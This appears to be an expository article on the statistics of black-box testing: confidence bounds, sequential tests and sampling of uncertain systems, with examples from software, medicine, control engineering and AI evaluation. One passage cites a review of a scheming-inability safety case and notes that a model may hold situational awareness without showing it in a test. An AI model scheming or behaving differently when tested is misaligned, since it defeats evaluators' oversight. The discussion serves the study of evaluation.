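# Statistical guarantees from black-box testing of systems with unknown internals

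## What a black-box test observes and what stays hidden

In black-box testing, a tester feeds inputs to a system and records the outputs without examining the mechanism that produces them. Engineers use this method on aircraft collision-avoidance software and self-driving cars, and auditors use it on AI models whose developers keep the internals private. A statistical guarantee is a claim about how often the system fails on inputs that nobody has tested. It always depends on assumptions about how the tester chose the inputs and what the system's internals could be, because many different systems, good and bad, could have produced the same recorded outputs.

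Testers can have different levels of access to a system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system. For a neural network, this means access to its weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes), and the ability to retrain it. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities from which a language model samples its words.

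A developer who holds every weight of a large neural network may still be testing a black box by the definition in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) count a system as a black box if its function is unknown or if it is too complex to reason about explicitly, and they put large neural networks in the second group. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that practically all useful safety assessments of AI are behavioural because nobody understands model internals well enough to base a rigorous evaluation on them. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), black-box access is the weakest access to a trained model but also the least an auditor should accept, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, whatever its inner workings.

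### The parts of a test

The letter θ stands for everything about the system that stays fixed during testing, including its code, weights, wiring, and the exact dimensions of its parts. Each value of θ that fits what the tester already knows is a possible system. The input, x, is whatever the tester chooses, such as a prompt or a flight scenario. The disturbance, w, is any random influence on the run that is not determined by x or θ, such as a gust of wind or sensor noise. The system also has an internal state, such as the contents of a memory or the number on a counter, which changes as the system runs according to rules fixed by θ.

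A run ends in an outcome, and a rule sorts outcomes into failures and the rest:

F(θ, x, w) = 1 if system θ fails on input x under disturbance w, and 0 otherwise.

The rule comes from a specification. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Any flight that breaks this rule is a failure. With language models, a person or a second model often marks the answers instead, so the marker's limits affect the recorded results. Mahran (2026) shows in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an evaluator who cannot tell two cases apart must apply the same standard to both, and so misgrades some reply whenever the right standards differ.

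Mahran offers two natural ways to define the boundary of a language model system, and either works if the tester uses it consistently. If the system is the bare model, a change to the standing instructions placed before each conversation is a different input. If the system is the deployed product, including its instructions, tools and method of choosing words, the same change produces a different θ, and strictly speaking, the old test results apply to a system that no longer exists.

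The tester faces a similar choice about randomness inside the model. Many language models pick each word by a random draw, controlled by a number called the seed. Mahran counts the seed as part of the input, so the same input always gives the same output. This works when the tester can set the seed, but it is better to put the seed in w if the tester cannot set it or cares about behaviour across all seeds.

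The test distribution, D, gives the probabilities with which the tester picks inputs. The use distribution, Q, gives the probabilities with which inputs arise once the system is in service; software engineers also call it the operational profile. The failure probability of a system is its chance of failing on one input from a stated distribution. For the test distribution,

p(θ) = E[F(θ, x, w)], with x drawn from D and w from its own distribution,

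where E stands for the average over the random draws. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) sets up the evaluation of language models in this form, averaging over the questions and over the answers that the model samples. Replacing D with Q gives the failure probability in use, which can be a very different number for the same θ.

Testers sometimes want D to differ from Q. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) distinguishes test suites that follow the expected operational profile from debugging suites, for which the tester picks the tests that seem most likely to expose a fault. Five failures in a hundred debugging tests may be useful to the programmer, but they don't estimate the failure rate in service.

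Most of the statistics also requires independent trials, meaning that once θ is fixed, the outcome of one run does not change the odds of the others. Testers usually draw each input afresh from D and return the system to the same starting state before every run. Leftover state breaks independence, for instance when the system stores an answer during one run and reuses it in the next. The tester can then treat a whole session as a single input, but this leaves far fewer trials.

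The system must also be independent of the test data. A model trained on the test questions will score better on them than on fresh ones, so *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists this independence among the conditions for treating test error as an estimate of expected error, though it allows that some dependencies do no harm. Hand-picked tests can also overlap. Google DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) in arguing that one of its models is unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals against its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) judged that the eleven tests amounted to about three distinct ones. Passing eleven tests that overlap this much is much weaker evidence than passing eleven drawn independently.

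### Why a finite record never identifies the system

A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it from its current state to the next by a fixed rule, and the experimenter sees only the outputs. In 1956 Edward F. Moore proved that for any such machine and any experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given exactly the same result, even though some further experiment would distinguish them from the first. This holds for experiments of any length, including those that use several identical copies of the machine.

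For example, suppose a box has two buttons and a lamp that lights up green or red after each press. In the harmless version, the lamp always turns green. The faulty version contains a counter. Pressing the left button adds one, pressing the right button resets the count to zero, and the twentieth left press in a row turns the lamp red. This requires only twenty internal states, one for each count from 0 to 19.

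Now suppose a tester resets the box before each trial and tries every sequence of up to 19 presses, 1,048,574 in all. The lamp stays green throughout, whichever box is being tested. Choosing each sequence based on earlier results, which *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calls adaptive evaluation, doesn't help here because every earlier result is the same. Testing all sequences of 20 presses would expose this counter but miss one that runs to 21. Any machine can be fitted with a counter of button presses that changes the output one press after the longest trial in the experiment.

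As Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, observation can establish that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more, because the rule the experimenter has inferred may be part of a larger machine's rule. Knowledge from another source can set an upper limit. Someone who knew from the parts list that any counter in the box stopped at 20 or below could settle the matter with a single run of 20 left presses.

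Moore's result does not rule out claims about the failure probability, p(θ). Suppose one input is a sequence of 20 presses from reset, and the tester chooses each press by tossing a fair coin. The faulty box then fails on exactly one of 1,048,576 equally likely sequences, so its p(θ) is a little under one in a million; for the harmless box it is zero. A tester who cannot tell which box they have may still be able to say that failures are rare under coin-toss pressing, which is the kind of claim statistical testing is meant to support. The claim depends on the input distribution, since the faulty box fails every time for a user who presses only the left button.

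Hidden differences in how two models compute their answers are easy to confuse with hidden differences in how they behave on untested inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways, one from robust features and the other from brittle shortcuts. If their behaviour is identical on every input, F is identical too, and their failure probabilities cannot differ until someone modifies them. In practice, testers know only that the models agree on the inputs they tried. A brittle shortcut is worrying because it gives a wrong answer on some other input, which is the kind of hidden difference Moore described. The DeepMind review describes a similar case. A model that shows no situational awareness in a test may have none, or may have it and not have acted on it in that instance.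 The test record is the same either way, but behaviour elsewhere could differ a good deal.

### Testing as learning from examples

If no finite record identifies the system, a tester needs another way to decide when to stop. Software engineers call this the question of test adequacy. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes an adequacy criterion as a stopping rule. For example, testing may end once every statement of the program has run at least once, but a black-box tester cannot apply this rule because the statements are hidden.

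This tester can treat the problem as inductive inference, which means learning a hidden rule from examples. Elaine Weyuker first explored the connection between testing and inductive inference in 1983, and *Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* (Walkinshaw, 2011) turns it into a procedure. The tester runs a set of tests, and a learning program infers a model, h, of the system from the results. The tester then draws a second set of tests from the same distribution, D, and counts how often h predicts the wrong output. If h predicts well, the first set must have exercised the system thoroughly enough to reveal how it behaves, at least on inputs like those drawn from D. If h predicts badly, the first set may have missed something, although a poor learning program could also be the cause.

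The learner faces Moore's problem in another form, since infinitely many finite-state machines fit any given set of tests. Even with three possible input symbols and no test longer than seven symbols, Walkinshaw calculates that up to about 1.5 × 10^7722 machines remain possible. Leslie Valiant devised a less demanding framework, now widely known as "probably approximately correct" learning. The learner must find, with high probability, a model that errs on only a small share of the inputs drawn from D, but need not find the true machine. For a restricted class of machines, one can calculate how many examples suffice. The distribution may be unknown, but it has to stay the same throughout.

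### Averages over inputs, systems and disturbances

Inputs are only one of the things a tester can average over. Take three possible systems and four inputs, ignore disturbances for the moment, and write 1 for a failure:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| System C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
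| Average over systems | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Averaging along a row, with all inputs equally likely, gives p(θ) for one system. Averaging down a column gives the chance that a randomly chosen system fails on one particular input, which Popov and Littlewood treat as the difficulty of that input. Doing both gives the figure in the corner, the average failure probability:

average failure probability = Σ S(θ) p(θ), summed over the possible systems,

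where S(θ) is the weight on system θ. These weights form the distribution over systems. For Popov and Littlewood they describe all the programs that developers might have written to meet the same requirements. They could equally describe the units coming off a production line, or somebody's degrees of belief about what is in the box. The arithmetic is indifferent to which. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, noted a "precise duality" between choosing an input and choosing a program, and in the table it amounts to swapping rows and columns. The interpretation is far from indifferent: the corner figure is 1/3, and no system in the table has a failure probability of 1/3.

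Disturbances turn the zeros and ones into fractions, because the same system may now fail on the same input in some runs and not in others. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which presents the US standards institute's statistical models for AI evaluation, has an example. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other asking whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, results varied less between runs of the same question than on the logic task, but more between questions. Asking one question a hundred times would reveal a good deal about the run-to-run variation but nothing about the variation between questions.

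NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the population.

An average is also weaker than a claim about most cases or every case. In one fleet of a thousand boxes, each box might fail on one input in a thousand. In another fleet of the same size, 999 boxes might never fail while the last fails on every input. The average failure probability is one in a thousand for both fleets, but "most boxes never fail" is true only of the second, and "every box fails on at most one input in a thousand" is true only of the first. Similarly, a box with a low failure probability can still fail every time on a particular input, as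 with the twenty left presses.

One failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, but the claim is much harder to prove. Corso and colleagues call the search for a failure falsification and treat it as a separate task from estimating how often failures occur. Proving that no disturbance can cause a failure is the task of verification, which normally uses a mathematical model of the system's internals. A black-box tester can prove this by testing alone only if the possible inputs are few enough to try them all, the system returns to the same state each time, and no disturbance can change the result.

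## Bounds for one fixed system tested on random inputs

Most systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, but testing a random sample can still give an upper bound on the failure probability. The calculation needs no distribution over systems, because the system θ is fixed and its failure probability p(θ), written p from here on, is a single unknown number. Only the record is random, because the tester drew the inputs at random and disturbances may have affected the runs.

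### A clean record

Each test passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is

(1 − p)^n.

A system that fails on one input in a thousand has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests, a 37% chance of passing 1,000, and just under a 5% chance of passing 2,995. A system that fails more often is less likely to pass. So after 2,995 tests without a failure, either the failure rate p is below 0.001 or the tester has seen a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening.

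To get the general bound, choose an error rate α (0.05 for 95% confidence) and find the value of p at which a clean record has probability exactly α. Solving (1 − p)^n = α gives

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n).

When the bound is small, it is very close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983. The rule works even for small samples. For 20 trials without a failure, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%. Some analysts split the 5% between an upper and a lower limit even when there are no failures, which gives about 3.7/n instead.

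*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to a patient's death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 for one series to 12 in 100 for another. The second limit is higher because that series was smaller, and a few dozen safe operations are compatible with a very dangerous procedure.

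*ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025) presents a tool that automates the same arithmetic inside software tests, for programs that make random choices as they run. The programmer states the highest acceptable failure probability and an error rate, and the tool calculates how many runs to do. At an error rate of 5%, that is 299 runs for a limit of 0.01 and 2,995 for a limit of 0.001. Every run uses the same input and only the disturbance w varies, so a pass bounds the failure probability on that one input.

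To check the tool, Christensen and colleagues planted eight bugs in a skip list, a data structure that uses random coin tosses to arrange its contents. They ran the test 1,000 times for each bug and found each one in at least 95.5% of runs. The two lowest detection rates, 95.5% and 96.0%, were for bugs that only the least likely arrangement could trigger. The detection rate is therefore only slightly above the 95% figure when a bug is about as rare as the programmer allowed for.

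### Records with failures and graded scores

The exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends the same reasoning to records with k failures. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which k or more failures would have that probability. A tester who wants only an upper bound can use 5% instead of 2.5% for the upper end, which for k = 0 gives the clean-record formula again. With one failure in the record, a tester needs 4,742 tests to support the claim that 2,995 tests without a failure would support.

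Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the 95% interval for a result Anthropic published about Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts, an observed rate of 1.2%. The interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

Many tests produce a graded score instead of a pass or a failure. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 covers any independent scores that lie between 0 and 1. The chance that the average of n scores differs from the true average by δ or more is at most

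2 exp(−2nδ²).

To estimate an average to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs 18,445 runs. (Christensen and colleagues put this at more than 70,000, but that is the figure for a margin of half a percentage point.)

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare failures. For 2,995 clean tests, its one-sided version gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate, while the exact method gives 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 million clean tests. The bound is loose because it must hold even for scores that vary as widely as their range permits, and the results of a system that almost never fails hardly vary.

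### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level describes the procedure. Whatever the true value of p, a tester who repeatedly follows the procedure with fresh random inputs will get a true bound at least 95% of the time. The bound from any particular set of test results is either true or false for that system.

One of the ProbTest experiments shows the difference. A software agent had learned to cross a small grid of slippery ice, and it was allowed to take too many steps in at most 1 run in 1,000. Over 100,000 runs, it did so about twice in 1,000. Christensen and colleagues repeated the 2,995-run test 100 times, and the agent failed 99 of them. In the remaining repeat, no run took too many steps, so the test gave a false bound. The agent didn't meet the requirement, but someone who saw only that repeat might think there was a 95% chance that it did. Christensen and colleagues make the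 same mistake when they write that, if all the runs pass, "the property holds with probability 1−ε", where ε is the error rate. They proved instead that a program over the limit will fail the test with at least that probability.

Among systems that pass every test, the share for which the bound is true can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Suppose a factory makes only systems with p = 0.002. About one in 400 of them will pass 2,995 tests without a failure, and the claim that p is below 0.001 will be false for every one that does. The same claim is always true in a factory that makes only flawless systems, even though the tester uses the same procedure and confidence level. The tester therefore can't say how likely a particular system is to be safe without knowing something about where it came from.

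### Stopping early

The calculations so far assume that the tester chose n in advance. In practice, people often look at the results and then decide whether to continue. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how well AI models read price charts, lists the usual reasons: budget limits, interim results and providers withdrawing a model partway through.

If a system's p is exactly 0.001, the claim "p is below 0.001" is false. A tester who makes the claim after 2,995 tests without a failure will make it wrongly 5% of the time. Suppose that, after one failure, the tester instead continues to 4,742 tests and makes the claim if there are no more failures. This second check adds 2.6 percentage points, raising the error rate to 7.6%. Each further check raises it again, and with no limit on the number of tests, the system would eventually pass.

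The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces complaints about it to 1940, when William Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. The paper also cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. ProbTest stops early too, rejecting a system at its first failure, but this is harmless because a system still has to get through the full number of runs to pass.

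Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave a method that allows a decision after every test. The tester picks a good value of p and a bad one, say 0.0001 and 0.001, and tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is under the bad value than under the good one. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean test lowers it by about 0.09%, and each failure multiplies it by ten. For error rates of about 5% in each direction, the tester accepts the system when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19. The tester therefore accepts the system if the first 3,270 tests are all clean, and rejects it if two of the first 1,800 fail.

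Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests with error rates at least as low, Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average when p equals one of the two named values. For values in between, it can need more observations than a fixed-length test. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses Wald's test to decide when a language model has produced enough sample answers to settle on the leading one. The test worked well there, but Wald's error guarantee did not apply, so the paper also develops a rule whose guarantee holds no matter when sampling stops.

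Such guarantees are called anytime-valid, and testers usually build them using an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that p is at least 0.001, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly 0.001. If the claim is true, no betting strategy gives the gambler an expected profit. A theorem of Jean Ville then limits the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 dollars to one in 20. The tester can check the total after every test and reject the claim if it reaches 20 dollars.

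A gambler who stakes everything on each test being clean reaches 20 dollars after 2,995 clean tests, the same number as in the fixed-sample calculation, but loses everything at the first failure and cannot recover. A more cautious gambler, who bets as if p were 0.0001, needs 3,327 clean tests but keeps a tenth of the money after a failure. With one failure in the record, the cautious gambler reaches 20 dollars after about 5,900 tests, whereas a tester who had fixed the number of tests in advance would have needed 4,742. This difference illustrates the point made by Ramdas and colleagues that the freedom to stop at any time may reduce statistical power.

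Running a bet like this against every possible value, and keeping the values that no bet has yet ruled out, produces a confidence sequence. This is a series of ranges, one after each test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds confidence sequences for a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. It uses earlier models' results to predict which questions the new model will get right, and uses those predictions to help choose the next question. The range narrows more slowly when the predictions are poor. On some datasets, picking questions uniformly at random did better than the more elaborate rules.

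### When the assumptions fail

A bound on failures in service is valid only if the trials are independent, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, the system stays the same, and the results are scored correctly. The calculation does not show whether these conditions hold.

Near-duplicate prompts commonly break independence. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompt templates at random and rewords each about 30 times to make 2,995 prompts. If the model treats all rewordings of a template alike, the test has only 100 independent items. A model that fails on one template in a thousand then has a 90% chance of passing every prompt, not the 5% the tester would calculate. After a test with no failures, the correct upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, thirty times the bound the tester would report.

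Real test sets usually fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 2,995 prompts carry about as much information as 881 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends computing the actual bound from a statistical model of the families.

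The choice of what to count as one trial also matters. In the Claude 2 test, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640, but the published figure of four is a number of prompts. Kaur points out that users receive responses, and that nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from that figure. Similarly, an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* likewise counts each whole episode as one score. Where trials may not be independent, Bayesian methods can assign a weight to that possibility.

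The other assumptions can also fail without the tests revealing it. Suppose a customer-service chatbot passes 2,995 random questions in English. If a tenth of its customers write in Spanish and it mishandles all of their questions, the failure probability in use is at least 10%, although the 0.1% bound is still correct for English questions. More generally, Kaur points out that a clean record places no upper limit on failures in use without an assumption linking the test distribution to the use distribution.

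If the supplier updates the chatbot after the first 2,000 tests, only the remaining 995 results apply to the system now in service, and their bound is 0.3%. The same problem arises when a developer repairs a fault halfway through testing and the tester still counts the earlier passes.

The bound applies only to failures that the person marking the answers notices. If the marker notices only half of the failures, 2,995 clean results show that noticed failures are rarer than one in 1,000, so the limit on all failures is one in 500. If the marker cannot recognise some type of failure, the results give no limit on how often it occurs. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse events when a trial reports none.

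### Checking many properties on one sample

A tester with 2,995 recorded runs will usually want to check them for several kinds of failure, such as rude replies, leaked data and wrong prices. Each check has a 5% chance of giving a false bound, and these chances can add up. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, notes that if two claims each hold with confidence 1 − δ, the confidence that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 2δ.

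Correcting for multiple properties takes relatively few extra tests if the properties are written down in advance. With 100 properties, the tester divides the 5% error rate by 100, allowing each one an error rate of 0.05%. The tester then needs 7,598 clean tests to support all 100 claims, about two and a half times the 2,995 needed for one.

A bound that relies on a finite list of candidate properties doesn't work when the tester chooses the property after seeing the results, because the list may then be infinite. For example, the tester could list the failures just recorded and choose the property "the model fails only on the prompts in this list". The test results would contain no exception to this property, however bad the model is. A guarantee for properties chosen afterwards has to limit how closely they can be tailored to the data.

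Learning theory measures this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of data points that a class of properties can divide into passes and failures in every possible way. Properties of the form "the pressure stays below t" have a VC dimension of 1. One recorded pressure can pass or fail, depending on t, but with two different pressures, no choice of t makes the higher one pass and the lower one fail. The VC dimension is infinite for the tailor-made lists of prompts.

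Blohm uses this measure to find how large a sample must be to contain at least one violation of every property in the class that the system violates with probability ε or more. Learning theorists call such a sample an ε-net. Once the tester has one, every property with a clean record has a violation probability below ε, all at the same time, and it no longer matters which of them the tester picks or when. A random sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

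s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − exp(−sε/8))),

where d is the VC dimension. The size and internal complexity of the system do not appear in the formula. For ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and d = 1, it gives about 41,300 tests, nearly fourteen times the number for a single property. For d = 2 it gives about 77,600.

These numbers are large because the formula covers every class of a given dimension, including the hardest. Particular classes can need far fewer runs. For the pressure limits, the tester can take the highest pressure in the sample as the limit. After 2,995 independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 will exceed it, and the same bound holds for every higher limit. Testing this whole class therefore takes no more runs than testing one property fixed in advance.

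Blohm applies the method to image classifiers, which can change their answer after a tiny alteration to the picture. For each test, Blohm measures how confident the network was and how small an alteration was enough to change its answer. The same sample can be used for every combination of a confidence threshold and a robustness threshold. However, a bound on how often answers are both confident and fragile can be uninformative when confident answers are rare. If only one input in 500 reaches the chosen confidence, a joint bound of one in 1,000 still allows half of those confident answers to be fragile. Blohm therefore estimates how often the network is that confident and divides the joint bound by a lower bound on that frequency.

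## Averaging over the systems that might be in the box

The bounds for one fixed system do not depend on where it came from. The average failure probability for systems from the same source is Σ S(θ) p(θ), where p(θ) is the failure probability of a system of kind θ and the weight S(θ) reflects how common that kind is. When the systems differ in continuous quantities, such as mass or resistance, an integral replaces the sum.

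Suppose a supplier ships three kinds of box. Of these, 90% never fail, 9% fail once in 1,000 runs and 1% fail once in 10. The average failure probability is

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00109.

If someone picks a box at random and runs it once, it fails with probability 0.00109, although no box has that failure rate. The worst 1% of boxes account for 92% of this probability. If 2% of boxes were this bad, with correspondingly fewer flawless ones, the average would nearly double to 0.00209. Doubling the share of middle boxes instead would raise it only to 0.00118. The average therefore depends mostly on how common the worst boxes are, and a tester who examines a few dozen boxes may not see one of them.

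The average failure probability also limits the share of systems that fail often. If 2% of systems had a failure probability of 0.1, the average would be at least 0.002. The share of systems with a failure probability of t or more is at most the average divided by t. For t = 0.1, the limit is 1.09%, and the true share is 1%.

### Where the weights come from

Sometimes the weights are frequencies in a real population. A factory may have 10,000 boxes in its warehouse, or a developer may train the same model many times from different random starting points and get a different θ each time. Anyone with access to the population can check the weights by drawing more systems from it. Popov and Littlewood's population of programs is mostly imaginary, because developers usually write only a few of the programs in it.

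Engineers often need weights before any units have been built, so they derive the weights from manufacturing tolerances. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, give the example of a capacitor with an intended value of 50 microfarads whose actual value could be anywhere from 30 to 70. They assume that errors in either direction are equally likely and that large errors are less likely than small ones. Many distributions fit that description, so the tolerances alone don't determine the average.

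The weights can also be degrees of belief. A tester who has one box of unknown origin might be 90% sure that it is flawless and think there is a 1% chance that it is the worst kind. The figure 0.00109 is then this tester's probability that the first run will fail. A colleague with different beliefs would get a different figure for the same box, even if neither made an arithmetic error. They can't check the weights by drawing more boxes, but the results of testing this one will give them reason to revise their beliefs.

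### Many boxes or many runs

A tester who can draw a new box at random for every run does not need to know the weights. Each run pairs a random box with a random input, so it fails with the average failure probability, independently of the other runs. The binomial bounds for one fixed system therefore also apply to the average. If 2,995 boxes each complete one run without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the average failure probability is below 0.001.

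Repeated runs on the same box are much weaker evidence about the average. The table shows how likely a tester is to see no failures in 3,000 runs with the supplier's three kinds of box.

| Boxes drawn | Runs on each box | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 30 | 29% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 90% |

The average is 0.00109 in every row, so the claim that it is below 0.001 is false. A tester who spreads the runs over 3,000 boxes will make this false claim less than 5% of the time. A tester who puts all the runs on one box and treats them as evidence about the supplier's average will make it 90% of the time, because nine boxes in ten are flawless. Runs on the same box are correlated, as are results from rewordings of the same prompt.

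### Estimating the share of bad systems

Control engineers have developed this kind of sampling in detail. In their terms, the "plant" is the machine they want to control, and the "controller" is the device that steers it. They usually know a plant's properties only approximately, so the controller has to work for a range of possible plants. In classical robust control, engineers look for a proof that the controller works for every plant in a stated region.

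Such proofs can be very hard to compute. Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998) note in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* that several of the key problems are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. This difficulty led researchers to a statistical approach called probabilistic robustness.

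The engineer first chooses a distribution over plants and a requirement, for example that the plant settles down after being knocked off course. The next step is to draw N plants independently and check the controller on each. Call a plant bad if the controller fails to meet the requirement on it. The rest is the clean-record calculation with plants in place of inputs. If more than a share ε of plants are bad, all N pass with probability less than (1 − ε)^N, and keeping this at or below a chosen error rate δ requires

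N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = δ = 0.01 this gives 459 plants. If all of them pass, the engineer can be 99% confident that at most 1% of plants are bad. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on how many properties are uncertain.

Before this result, engineers could use the Chernoff bound, which for this purpose is the same as Hoeffding's inequality:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At the same settings, the classical formula requires about 26,500 plants. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, describe their sample size as "much smaller than that of classical results", but it also provides less information. With 26,500 plants, an engineer can estimate the share of bad plants to within one percentage point, whatever that share is. The smaller sample gives only an upper limit on the share, and only if every drawn plant passes.

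Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give a formula that allows for m bad plants in the sample:

N ≥ (1/ε) × (m + ln(1/δ) + √(2m ln(1/δ))).

At ε = δ = 0.01, this formula gives 865 plants if the engineer will accept one bad plant in the sample, and 1,640 if the engineer will accept five. It overestimates the number needed, since an exact binomial calculation for one bad plant gives 662. Alamo and colleagues allow for bad plants because a designer may be unable to find a controller that works on every sampled plant. Their method tests one candidate controller after another, and the sample has to grow a little each time so that repeated attempts don't raise the overall error rate.

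The engineer can also use the worst performance in the sample as the limit, as with the highest recorded pressure, and have confidence 1 − δ that at most a fraction ε of plants perform worse.

Bai and colleagues tried this on a plant with four uncertain properties, each scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The plant is stable if a number calculated from these properties is negative. They drew 4,603 plants, enough for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, and the highest value was −0.0000042. They concluded with 99% confidence that at most one plant in 1,000 has a higher value. A region in which every plant is certain to be stable could extend at most 0.01 from the centre in each direction, so the sampled region has at least 6.25 million times its volume.

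The larger region contains plants that fail the stability condition, because the calculated number cannot be negative when the first property is exactly 0.01. These plants form a slice with no thickness, so a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of selecting one. The statistical claim can therefore be true even though not every plant is stable.

The sample also doesn't show how bad the worst plant is. To come within 0.05 of the worst plant on every property, a draw usually has to land in a cube 0.1 wide. That takes about 10,000 draws on average with four properties and about ten billion with ten. Bai and colleagues point out that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of properties, except in unusual cases where a large share of plants are about equally bad.

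A limit on the share of bad systems gives only a loose limit on the average failure probability. Suppose a tester counts a box as bad if it fails more than once in 1,000 runs, and finds no bad boxes among 459. Up to 1% of boxes could still be bad, and those could fail every time. The average failure probability could therefore be as high as about 0.011, ten times the true average for the supplier's boxes.

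The method also needs a way to tell whether each drawn system is bad. Control engineers usually work with a mathematical model, so they can calculate whether each simulated plant is stable. *Randomized Methods for Control of Uncertain Systems* (Dabbene and Tempo, 2015) reports that this kind of analysis relies largely on such simulations, and lists applications from aircraft to hard disk drives. A black-box tester has to run each system instead. If a box fails on one run in 10, the tester needs 44 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing a failure. Checking 459 boxes for even this obvious fault therefore takes about 20,000 runs.

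Simulation makes it easy to draw many systems, but the draws come from the engineer's own description of what might be in the box. If that description leaves out a kind of fault, simulating more systems will not reveal it. A tester with one real system (N = 1) and no model is worse off, because even if the tester knew that the system was good, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of bad systems would be 95%.

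### Choosing the distribution

The sample-size formula works for any distribution over plants, but the share of bad plants depends on which distribution the engineer chooses. Bai and colleagues show that, for the same controller and the same possible plants, this share is 0 if the distribution puts no weight on the bad plants and 1 if it puts no weight on the good ones.

Less extreme choices of distribution also affect the average. Lagoa and Barmish consider a weight on a spring whose stiffness lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Under a slowly varying push, the distance the weight moves per unit of force is almost exactly 1 divided by the stiffness. If every stiffness in the range is equally likely, the average distance per unit of force is 2.31. If a precise factory keeps the stiffness close to 0.5, the average is 2.00. The first average is higher because making the spring softer by a given amount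 increases the distance more than making it stiffer by the same amount reduces it.

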